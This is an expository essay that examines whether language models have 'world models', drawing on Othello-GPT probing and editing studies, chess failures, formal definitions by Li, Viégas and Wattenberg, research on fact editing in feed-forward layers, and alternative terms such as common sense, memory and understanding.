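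Barenholtz applied the same check to a claim about a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported that they could tell from its activations what a fictional character was feeling, even when the story never named the emotion. The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used similar ones from another group, with 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. For example, the vocabulary alone makes it easy to recognise that a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife is desperate. But Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same, and they changed the model's behaviour by editing its activations. Barenholtz acknowledges that word vectors can't explain either result.

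### Illegal moves and invented knights

Critics often start with what models get wrong. In a 2025 essay on generative AI's failure to induce robust models, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that chatbots can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. Turing's 1949 chess program avoided illegal moves because it kept an explicit record of the position.

Kreinin (2025), in *LLMs aren't world models*, describes the same problem in his own games. A programmer and modest chess player, he deliberately made weak moves that a model would rarely have seen. At about move 10, the model tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When he tried again in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9. He concludes that language models, despite training on an enormous number of games, have not learned that legal moves depend on where the pieces are. He thinks this is because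 learning it would hardly improve their predictions of chess text.

The specialised chess networks show that next-token prediction as such doesn't cause the failure. The one that Toshniwal and colleagues trained nearly always named a legal square for the piece to be moved, even late in a game. An illegal move also doesn't show that a network has no representation of the board. The Othello network trained on championship games sometimes predicts illegal moves, yet probes can read most of the board from its activations. Kreinin's opponent may have had no representation of the board, or one that became unreliable in unusual positions, and only examining its activations could distinguish the two.

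His other examples are about knowledge rather than tracking. He asked a model for the formula that the image editor Krita uses to combine a partly transparent layer with the layer beneath it. In the simplest case this is a weighted average,

result = α × upper colour + (1 − α) × lower colour

where α is the opacity of the upper layer. The model replied that the normal mode uses no formula and simply displays the upper layer. Kreinin admits that a differently worded question can produce a correct explanation. In his view, this only shows that the model knows which words follow which question. That is a possible explanation, but people also give wrong answers about things they understand, and he reports no systematic test. He says himself that he doesn't see how anyone could quantify the problem.

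Kreinin's position is more moderate than his title suggests. He accepts that language models learn some things about the world, but says that they do so "by accident", so nobody can rely on that knowledge across any broad, well-defined range of situations. This is compatible with every probe result in the field. A model with a map of the world in its activations may still lose track of a chess game, and he is right that users need assurance that it won't.

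Both critics were writing about models from 2025 or earlier, and Kreinin expects individual examples to stop working as companies train on similar questions. He therefore predicts more generally that language models will always be able to teach standard material while failing at basic but novel questions on the same subject.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests something close to this. It consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. A model that had only learned which words follow which questions should do badly, because its training text can't have included the rules of games that are new to it. Success in such games is therefore evidence against Kreinin's prediction.

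To do well in these games, a system has to predict what its actions will do, a part of a world model that the Othello edits never tested. But the scores measure behaviour, not how the network represents the knowledge. A model can write down the rules it has discovered and the current position, then read them back later. In that case some of the state is in the text, and a probe would find it in the activations only when the model reads its notes.

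## Has "world model" been given a testable definition?

The definition of "world model" determines whether a language model's success in an unfamiliar video game shows that it has one. An operational definition would settle this by stating which measurement shows that the term applies. Several people who know the evidence well think researchers share no such definition.

Mitchell ends her review of the Othello work, *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, by noting that the notion of a world model "is not rigorously defined". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) found no standard method for deciding whether a language model has one. They attribute this to the vagueness of the term and the difficulty of designing experiments that can distinguish an internal model from shallow heuristics. In one study they discuss, researchers asked GPT-4 to write small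 text games after showing it an example. The games ran in 28% of cases, or 57% when GPT-4 could correct its code after reading the error messages. The researchers assumed that a system able to write a working game can also simulate the task internally. Millière and Buckner call this "very tentative evidence", because nobody had looked for such a simulation in GPT-4's activations.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and complain that results are often incomparable because people use "world model" in different senses. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it helps an agent succeed. Zidan and colleagues add that a realistic video generator may be called a world model even though it can't predict the effects of actions, while a small model that plans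 well may seem too limited to count as one.

The term's several senses would do little harm if each had its own test. The more serious problem is that, without a test, no result can count against the claim that a network has a world model. If a probe fails, a believer can say that the network stores the state in another form. If the network makes an illegal move, the believer can say that it has a good model but made a temporary error in tracking the board. A sceptic can attribute any success to a larger collection of heuristics. Researchers showed that some of these explanations were right for Othello-GPT and the taxi network, but they could do so only because they had specified what they were looking for.

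Mitchell suggests asking what questions a world model should be able to answer, how easily the agent should get the answers, and how far the model should help it adapt to new situations. For Othello-GPT, one might ask who owns the disc on D4, whether a weighted sum of the network's activations gives the answer, and whether the network could handle a larger board. These questions make a claim more specific, but they leave open how good the answers must be. Mitchell's definition requires that a model not take "too much work" to use, but she doesn't say how to measure work.

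### A definition that every language model meets

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, shows how little a formal definition may demand. He defines a world model by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and the probabilities of the initial states. For a language model, he takes the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token as the action. The transition function adds the chosen token to the text:

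*T*(*s*, *a*) = *s* followed by *a*

In Othello, if the state is the move list "E3, D3" and the action is C5, the new state is "E3, D3, C5". This prediction is always correct because the state contains no discs to flip. An untrained network has the same perfect transition function, and so does the program that only looks up past games, because adding a token to a list requires no learning.

Dubois acknowledges that this is a degenerate case with a trivial transition, and that everything the network has learned is in its choice of the next token. He wants to show that LeCun distinguishes too sharply between language models and world models, and he describes intermediate designs that predict several tokens, a summary of the future text or the network's own next activations. But he also claims that his framing predicts internal representations like the board in Othello-GPT. It can't predict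 them, because it applies equally to an untrained network, whose activations reveal little more than which squares are occupied. He also uses "world model" in two senses, since the board is a different state from the list of moves.

The usual equations for transitions, observations and rewards have a similar weakness. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) points out that many tasks fit them without serving the purpose of a world model. Fitting the equations is easy when researchers are free to choose what counts as a state.

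### Two paths to the same board

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg tried to write a definition that excludes such cases and found it surprisingly difficult. They treat a network as a function from inputs to outputs, cut it at some layer, and add the world that produced the input. The table shows what their symbols stand for in Othello-GPT and in an example they give, a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron in that network turned out to show whether a review was positive or negative.

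| Symbol | Meaning | Othello-GPT | Review network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | The world | Games in progress | People writing reviews, with their opinions |
| *X* | The data | Lists of moves | Text of the reviews |
| *Z* | Activations at the cut | Activations after the seventh layer | Activations of the neurons |
| *Y* | The output | A probability for each possible move | A probability for each possible character |
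| *M* | The world model | The board, as "mine", "yours" and "empty" | The writer's sentiment |

The function α turns the world into data, for example by recording the moves of a game. The layers before the cut compute *f*₁, which turns data into activations, and the layers after it compute *f*₂, which turns activations into output. Two more functions map to the model, φ₁ from the world and *g* from the activations.

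There are now two ways to find out who owns each disc in a game *w*. Someone can look at the game and write down the answer, which is φ₁. Or someone can record the moves, run them through the first part of the network and apply a probe, which is *g*. The activations contain the world model *M* if both ways give the same result:

φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

After "E3, D3", for example, both should give "yours" for D4.

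Both φ₁ and *g* must also belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Otherwise, someone could pick any function *g*, call its outputs *M*, and define φ₁ as the path through the network. The two paths would then agree by construction, and every network would count as having a world model. For *g*, "simple" often means linear, but it can also mean reading one neuron or using a small two-layer probe. Choosing a class for φ₁ is harder because nobody has a mathematical description of people writing reviews. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore allow functions that a person can understand, such as labelling a review as positive.

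### Excluding the trivial cases

Even with simple functions, the two paths can agree just because the data already contains the model in an easily readable form. Suppose a network receives the angle of a pendulum at successive moments. The difference between two angles gives the approximate speed, so a linear probe could find the speed even if the network had only passed its input along. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a theorem by Floris Takens, which implies that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are enough to reconstruct a system whose state has *n* dimensions.

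They therefore call a world model **learned** only if no comparably simple function *h* gets the same result directly from the data, with *h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*₁(*x*)). This excludes Dubois's trivial case, where the model is the input. By this standard, they say, more work is needed before anyone can call Gurnee and Tegmark's map learned, because word statistics already contain much of the geography.

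The task may also require the network to represent the model. If a network is trained to report the sentiment of a review, we would expect to find sentiment in its activations. A world model is **emergent** only if no simple function recovers it from the output, meaning that no simple *h* satisfies *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *g*(*z*). This differs from the more common use of "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

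As with any probe result, a learned and emergent model might still have no effect on the output. In the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

To exclude such cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg choose some aspect *A* of the output, which a function *h* picks out. The world model is **causal** if it determines that aspect through some function φ₂:

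*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*))

They also require *A* to vary, since anything could trivially determine an aspect that never changes. In the review network, *A* is the tone of its text. The network continued reviews negatively when researchers fixed the neuron at 0 and positively when they fixed it at 1.

However, the neuron doesn't determine the next character, so the world model is only one influence on the output. A world model is **causally complete** if it determines the whole output, with *f*₂(*z*) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)). Someone who knew *M* could then predict what the network does without any other information about the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think causally complete world models may be possible for artificial tasks, but they doubt that anyone will ever find one in ChatGPT.

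Finally, a world model is **local** if the equations hold only for some part *W*′ of the world. The distinction helps avoid mistaking a model of one domain for a general one. The earlier study of beakers and other changing objects, for example, did not show that the representation played any role when the text was about something else. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

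### How Othello-GPT does

The table applies these conditions to the network trained on random games. Each square of the board is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the simple class for *g* is linear functions.

| Condition | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The two paths agree | Met, approximately | Linear probes identify 99.6% of squares correctly |
| Learned | Partly met | The move list gives occupied squares linearly, but not their owners |
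| Emergent | Untested | No reported probe reads the board from the 60 output numbers |
| Causal | Met, approximately | Edits change the predicted moves as the rules require |
| Causally complete | Partly met | The board explains most of the output, but less reliably late in the game |
| Local | Met | It follows from the causal result, which covers ordinary games |

The "learned" condition is only partly met, because the "empty" label was already in the data. Li and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2022 paper that a square is occupied if its token appears anywhere in the list of moves, and a weighted sum can detect that. Which player owns an occupied square is harder to read from the moves. In Garg's comparison, adding the network's activations to simple facts about the moves raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 81% to 99%.

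The "emergent" condition would be easy to test by training a linear probe to read the board from the output. The probe would probably fail because, as argued earlier, a list of legal moves contains too little information to determine the board. It could still succeed, because the network gives each illegal move its own tiny probability, and those probabilities might contain information about the board. Nanda and colleagues could still read the board with 99.5% accuracy after the last layer, so the information remains until the step that produces the output.

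For the "causal" condition, *A* is the set of moves that the network treats as legal and φ₂ is the rule for legal moves. The edits that produced impossible boards are particularly useful because Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing the equation on activations that no input would produce. Their diagram shows a single cut through the network, but the successful edits changed several layers, so Li and colleagues treat those edits as a series of cuts.

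Researchers can check one consequence of causal completeness without editing anything. If the board determined the whole output and the probe read the board correctly, two move lists that led to the same board would produce the same output. This network nearly passed that check in Vafa and colleagues' compression test, which compares only the continuations a network accepts. Even so, Nanda and colleagues conclude from the network's behaviour late in the game that the board "does not explain the entire model".

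### What counts as simple, and how close is close enough?

The verdict on Othello-GPT depends on the choice of *M* and on which functions count as simple. If *M* labels discs as black or white and *g* must be linear, the network has no world model of the board. It has one if *g* can be a two-layer probe, or if *g* stays linear but *M* labels discs as "mine" or "yours". The definition allows all three verdicts if each researcher states these choices, but the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model means little without them.

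With no limit on the map's complexity, even interventions would be worthless as evidence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently complex map can perfectly align any deep network with any algorithm. The study intervened by swapping parts of the activations between two inputs, then measured alignment by checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. On two tasks, networks with random weights scored almost perfectly. The maps also worked on inputs not used to find them, so ordinary testing on new data would not have exposed the problem.

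The edits by Nanda and colleagues are much less open to this objection, because each one adds a fixed vector. But the idea that a network stores the information it uses in linear form is a guess. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), neuroscientists disagree over whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive, and one study found clearly nonlinear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. The paper reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation of this kind. Linear probes are therefore a sensible default for language models, although researchers who mostly look for linear representations are likely to miss nonlinear ones.

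The two paths never match exactly in a real network, so researchers must also decide how close they have to be. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set no threshold. In an appendix, they accept that results well above chance but far from perfect can be evidence of a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

Lowering the threshold makes the basic match easier to achieve but the "learned" and "emergent" conditions harder to meet, because these require that no simple function of the input or output also reach the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a linear function of simple facts about the moves would also pass, so Othello-GPT's board would no longer count as learned. At 95%, only the probe on the activations passes. A better measure would be how much the activations add to what a simple function of the input can achieve, as in Garg's normalised score.

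Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who wrote the definition, also worked on the 2022 Othello study, which Li led. Wattenberg worked on the 2023 follow-up too. They designed the definition partly to describe such experiments, so Othello-GPT largely satisfying it does not independently confirm that the definition is good. In its favour, applying it does not confirm every popular claim, as their caution about the geographical map shows. A better test would be for other groups to apply it to networks where nobody knows the answer beforehand.

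Even if a network satisfies every equation in the definition, there is still a philosophical question about whether it represents the real world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) warns against inferring this too quickly from a match in structure. The random Othello games were produced by a program applying the rules, without physical discs. The network's activations would match the same game on a wooden board equally well, so the match alone can't establish whether they represent the program's game or a physical one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg avoid claims about understanding, and their definition is useful without an answer to this question.

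### Adding the effects of actions

The definition's largest omission is deliberate: *M* has to represent the present state, but nothing has to predict how an action would change it. Chu and colleagues make that prediction the core of a world model. They distinguish three levels of capability:

- A predictor gets a single step right.
- A simulator combines steps into longer sequences that respond to the chosen actions and obey the laws of the domain.
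- An evolver revises its own model when new evidence contradicts its predictions.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, ask for a more detailed model, which should capture the properties of individual objects and how they interact with one another and with their environment. They also consider when data are sufficient to recover these components, since two different causal models can fit the same observations.

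One might try to add dynamics to the diagram by requiring that the board after a move follow from the board before it. If *T*ₐ is the rule for how move *a* changes the board, the requirement would be

*g*(activations after *a*) = *T*ₐ(*g*(activations before *a*))

Othello-GPT approximately meets this requirement, but only because the probe recovers the correct board each time. The equation would hold even if the network computed every board from scratch.

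A more informative test would edit the disc on D4, give the network another move, and check whether the probe's output matches the board that the rules would produce from the edited position. But a failure would be hard to interpret because the original moves are still in the input, so the network might restore the old disc even if it could have applied the rules to the new one.

*A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) studies dynamics in small artificial worlds where every rule is known. One world is an 11 by 11 grid that wraps around at the edges, with ten reversible actions, such as shifting the position or swapping its coordinates. Transformers received a starting position and up to six actions and had to name the final position. The tests also included sequences of seven to twelve actions, sequences that undo themselves, and different sequences that lead to the same position.

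The study requires more than successful probes and edits to show that the network has a reusable model of an action. Researchers must also find one operation that turns the activations for any state into those for the state that follows the action. These operations should obey the same laws as the actions they stand for. In the grid world, 21 of the 45 pairs of actions give the same result in either order, so the corresponding operations should too. The study's subtitle, "State Signals Without Global Affine Closure", indicates that it found signs of the state but no affine operation (weighted sums plus a constant) that worked everywhere.

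*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) examines a model that controls a robot arm. The model receives an image of the scene, so finding the scene in its activations would prove little. The study therefore tests whether the activations predict how the model's representation of the scene will change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps.

Researchers can also test dynamics through behaviour alone. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict the next state of text-based environments over many turns. With enough suitable training data, the models kept the state coherent over long sequences and helped other agents make safer decisions, although the results depended on how well the data covered the situations they faced. The models satisfy much of what Chu and colleagues ask for, but their world model is not emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, because the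 training task is to output the state. Asking for the next state is the easiest way to test whether a model predicts the effects of actions, but if the model was trained to answer, its success lacks the surprise that made Othello-GPT interesting.

### Was the term ever without a test?

Researchers had already operationalised "world model" before 2025, contrary to the claim that nobody had. In 2022, Li and colleagues counted prediction errors after edits to the board, and in 2024, Vafa and colleagues published a formal definition with numerical scores. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, cited several experiments in which researchers inferred a network's implicit world model and compared it with the truth. It called the evidence "at best mixed".

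Philosophers had also worked on the broader notion of representation. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed three criteria in 2023: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She spent most of her paper turning these criteria into tests with probes and related methods. Millière and Buckner adopted the criteria in 2024 and concluded that Othello-GPT offers tentative evidence of world models, at least in toy domains.

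Even these criteria were not generally accepted. *Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation requirement and objects that tying representation to one task makes it less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs and adds coherence and uniformity as requirements. So before 2025 researchers had tests for particular senses of "world model" but no common standard, and the checks for trivial cases were spread across different papers.

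The 2025 definition brought many of those checks together, but it has not ended the disagreement. *MetaOthello* claims that recent work "has converged on a working definition" of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the latent state. But the two sources it cites for this add further conditions. Millière and Buckner's definition mentions consistency with the dynamics of the real world, and Mitchell requires an abstract model that is easy to use.

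People who study small networks agree more in practice. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* trains networks of almost identical design on Othello and on an environment called Rayworld, then fits both a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe to each network. Reporting both shows how much the result depends on the choice of probe.

Outside that group, definitions diverge. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing power. The definition does not specify a measurement, and the paper notes in a footnote that other papers use the phrase differently. *WorldFoundry* still lists the lack of a precise, shared foundation as one of the main obstacles to research on generative world models.

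Li, Viégas and Wattenberg provide a template for an operational definition, but someone has to fill it in. "Language models have a world model" is not testable as it stands. In the story of Anna's key, a testable version would be that a linear probe can read from a particular layer who has the key, that no linear function of the words does nearly as well, and that editing this information changes the model's answers about where the key is. Anyone making the claim would also have to specify which stories it covers and how many errors would refute it.

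## Would "common sense", "long-term memory" or another term be more precise?

A testable claim about a world model has to name a state, a probe, a baseline and a test of use. A term that already specified some of these would be convenient. To improve on "world model", a replacement should have a clear meaning and an agreed measure, and it should cover the best-supported finding in this debate, the representation of the board in Othello-GPT's activations.

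### Common sense

The computer scientist John McCarthy made common sense a goal of AI in his 1959 paper "Programs with Common Sense". He proposed that a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what it is told. In his example, someone is at a desk at home, has a car there and wants to get to the airport. The program should conclude that the person has to walk to the car and drive. In a 2015 review, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus described common sense as a vast stock of everyday knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and the ability to reason with it.

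The best-known test of common sense uses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. The test's designers hoped that word statistics would not help, because the sentences differ so little, but by 2019 language models trained on similar sentences were right more than 90% of the time.

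These scores didn't settle whether the models had common sense, because some of the sentences allow a shortcut. In "The towel dried the plate because it was absorbent", a system only has to associate "absorbent" with "towel". Later benchmarks filtered out many such sentences, but a filter removes only the shortcuts its designers can detect. As with the two Othello programs, correct answers don't show how a system arrived at them.

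Common sense also has little to do with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. The network has only received moves, so it has no information about suitcases or towels, and the current colour of the disc on D4 is not everyday knowledge. A system could also answer every question about polyester salads without keeping track of anything.

Replacing "world model" with "common sense" may even be circular. In his 2022 position paper, LeCun asks why people can act well in situations they have never met. The answer, as quoted in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, "may lie in the ability... to learn world models". He also describes common sense as a collection of models of the world that let an agent judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. On this description, explaining world models as common sense means explaining them as models of the world.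 Li, Viégas and Wattenberg list both "common sense" and LeCun's "internal models of how the world works" among the vague notions they want to move beyond.

Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, distinguishes common sense from memory. She told Scientific American that in a future system the language model could supply "language and common sense to communicate", while a separate world model would supply "spatial temporal memory". The article opens with an example where both might help. In a generated video, a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat later turns into a sofa. It's common sense that furniture doesn't change shape, but only a record of this particular scene would show which piece of furniture was there. Kanazawa doesn't propose renaming anything, and in the same article she says that language models already have "a very good world model".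 Her distinction between general knowledge and a record of one changing scene is useful, but "memory" could refer to either.

### Several kinds of long-term memory

Psychologists distinguish long-term memory from working memory, which holds what a person is using at the moment. They divide long-term memory into semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for events a person has lived through, and procedural memory for skills. Knowing that an Othello board has 64 squares is semantic, remembering losing a game last Sunday is episodic, and spotting captures at a glance is largely procedural.

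When people say that chatbots lack long-term memory, they often mean something like episodic memory. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* criticizes language models for having no "long-term memory of interaction". Using a model doesn't change its weights, so it retains nothing from yesterday's conversation unless another program saves notes and adds them to today's input. This limitation concerns what lasts from one conversation to the next, whereas Othello-GPT needs to track the board only for the length of a game.

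Research on facts in a network's weights is closer to semantic memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied the small network inside each layer, known as the feed-forward layer. Leaving out constants, it computes

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

where *x* is the vector for a token. Each row of *K* is a "key", which the layer compares with *x*. The function *f* sets negative results to zero, and the layer then adds up the matching rows of *V*, the "values", in proportion to how well each key fitted.

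Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked a graduate student in the field to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", and those in the upper layers to topics, such as television programmes.

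A typical input activates hundreds of keys in each layer, so the memory does not work like a filing cabinet with one fact per drawer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single value.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to locate individual facts in GPT-2 XL. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored its activations as it predicted "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They repeated this noisy run but restored one activation vector to its original value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that vector carried information relevant to the answer.

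Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then edited the weights. They treated a weight matrix *W* in a middle feed-forward layer as a memory in which the key *k* retrieves the value *Wk*. To make the key for the Space Needle retrieve a new value *v* that leads to "Paris", they replaced *W* with

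*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits how much the edit disturbs other memories. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, so the edited matrix retrieves the new value. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the edit's success rate alone is weak evidence about where the network had stored the old fact.

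Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that another model, GPT-J, gets right. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where the noise-and-restore method finds that fact. But the correlation between edit success and the method's results was slightly negative in layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the method's results raised this only to 94.8%. An edit can evidently override a fact from a layer that doesn't hold it.

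The edits also don't spread as a change of knowledge should. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, reasoned that a model edited to say that Canada's capital is Rome should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and that an edit about what a dentist does for a toothache should carry over to "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues' method failed both kinds of test. Niu and colleagues also applied another method for locating facts to the difference between "this" and "these", and traced it to just two neurons in the model BERT. They conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of wording and that the usual view of them as a store of knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification".

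Recent work has qualified that view but not abandoned it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the results of the noise method on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes feed-forward layers as a place where models store facts. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that edits work less well when people ask natural questions or make many edits in a row. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites a study in which masking less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits. It also notes that models can often recite facts from their training but fail to combine them. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) fairly describes transformers as storing facts in a "distributed but partially localizable form".

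### The rules are in the weights, the board is not

"Long-term memory" is therefore a reasonable name for much of what a network keeps in its weights. It fits both the locations of places that Gurnee and Tegmark found and Othello-GPT's general knowledge of the game. For example, the neuron that detects a capture from F2 works like a key with its value. In psychological terms, Othello-GPT's knowledge is closer to procedural than to semantic memory, since the network can apply the rules but cannot state them.

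"Long-term memory" describes the model's knowledge of the rules but not its representation of the current board, which made Othello-GPT famous. The weights are the same in every game, so the colour of the disc on D4 can only appear in the activations.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose world model is its position on a floor plan. The room's layout rarely changes, so it could be in long-term memory, but the robot's position changes every second. Without knowing its position, the robot couldn't use even a perfect floor plan to work out which way to turn.

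*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the same distinction between facts fixed during training, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and a board that changes during the game. Editing the weights so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris therefore affects every later prompt, whereas flipping D4 in the activations affects only that run of the network.

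"Working memory" comes closer, because it refers to information in use at the moment. But the term describes only how long the network keeps information, not what that information is. A network that kept only the list of moves in working memory would have no representation of the board.

### Understanding

Both sides often frame the dispute as one about understanding, and two recent philosophical accounts use Othello-GPT as a main example. Beckmann and Queloz, who also worked on the analysis of the taxi network, distinguish three varieties:

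- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model announced that it was the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts, either fixed ones or ones that change as the input goes on.
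- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them.

They place Othello-GPT in the middle group, as a case where the facts change. They also consider the objection that finding a board in a network with a probe is no reason to say that the network understands the board. A classifier could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, yet nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. They reply that a linear probe can read the board, that the probe's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that edits change the predicted moves. Their own two-dimensional plot of the directions shows a recognisable grid, but they haven't tested whether the network uses this arrangement.

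Their reply shows that the board representation isn't just an artifact of a powerful classifier, but it doesn't distinguish Othello-GPT from the climate model, which might well pass the same tests. Jet streams are bands of strong wind, so a weighted sum of the model's wind speeds would probably find one, and changing those winds would change the forecast. Someone who still denies that the climate model understands jet streams must mean something by "understanding" that these tests don't measure.

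If discs far from a move affect its probability, that doesn't show that the network has a better grasp of the position. Beckmann and Queloz also cite the saliency maps of the network trained on championship games, where distant discs have this effect, and take it as a sign that the network grasps the board as a connected system. But that network failed Vafa and colleagues' compression test, while the network trained on random games nearly passed despite its much narrower maps. The wide influence may reflect strategy.

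Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a deliberately thin definition that leaves out consciousness and explanation. A system understands a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without simply memorising it.
- Fixed conventions connect the model to the target, such as which token stands for which square.
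- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn makes "without memorising" precise by comparing lengths of description. If *D* is the data and *H* is what the system has learned, the system has found some regularity only if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

This means that describing *H*, and then whatever *H* leaves open about the data, takes fewer bits than listing the data. Freeborn doesn't calculate this for Othello-GPT, but a rough estimate is possible. Twenty million games of about 60 moves contain 1.2 billion moves. Listing each move as one of 60 squares takes log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits, or about 7.1 billion bits for all of them. The network's 25 million weights take 0.8 billion bits at 32 bits each. If the network narrows every move down to about ten legal ones, each move takes another log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which adds 4.0 billion. The total of 4.8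 billion is well below 7.1 billion, so the network meets the condition. But a short program with the rules of Othello would need only thousands of bits instead of the network's 0.8 billion.

That gap fits what Freeborn calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that deep learning systems often track real regularities, but through many locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles. For contrast, Freeborn trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 60% of the possible pairs. For a long time the model got almost none of the others right, and then its accuracy on them rose abruptly to nearly 100%. By then its scores followed a simple wave-like pattern that depends mainly on the sum of the two numbers, as the rule requires. The local rules that Lin and colleagues found in Othello-GPT are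 much less unified.

Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT understands the game and the state of its board. He is more cautious about language models. He says people tend to conflate two questions about them: whether a model understands language, and whether that gives it any understanding of the world the language describes.

"Understanding" applies to the board on both accounts, but it can't replace "world model" because both explain understanding in terms of an internal model. It also adds claims about concepts, compression or general principles, each of which needs its own test. People who disagree about whether the network has a model of the board are unlikely to agree more easily about whether it understands the game.

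### Terms that claim less

"State tracking" describes a task that researchers can measure from a model's outputs, as Toshniwal and colleagues did with chess, or by probing its internal activations after every move. The term fits Othello-GPT well, though it may wrongly suggest that the network has to compute each board by updating the previous one.

"Latent-state representation" is the most exact name for what the Othello experiments found, because it refers to a state inside the network. It doesn't imply that the network can plan, imagine other moves or play on a larger board, which makes the term useful for reporting a result but less useful for explaining what the result is good for.

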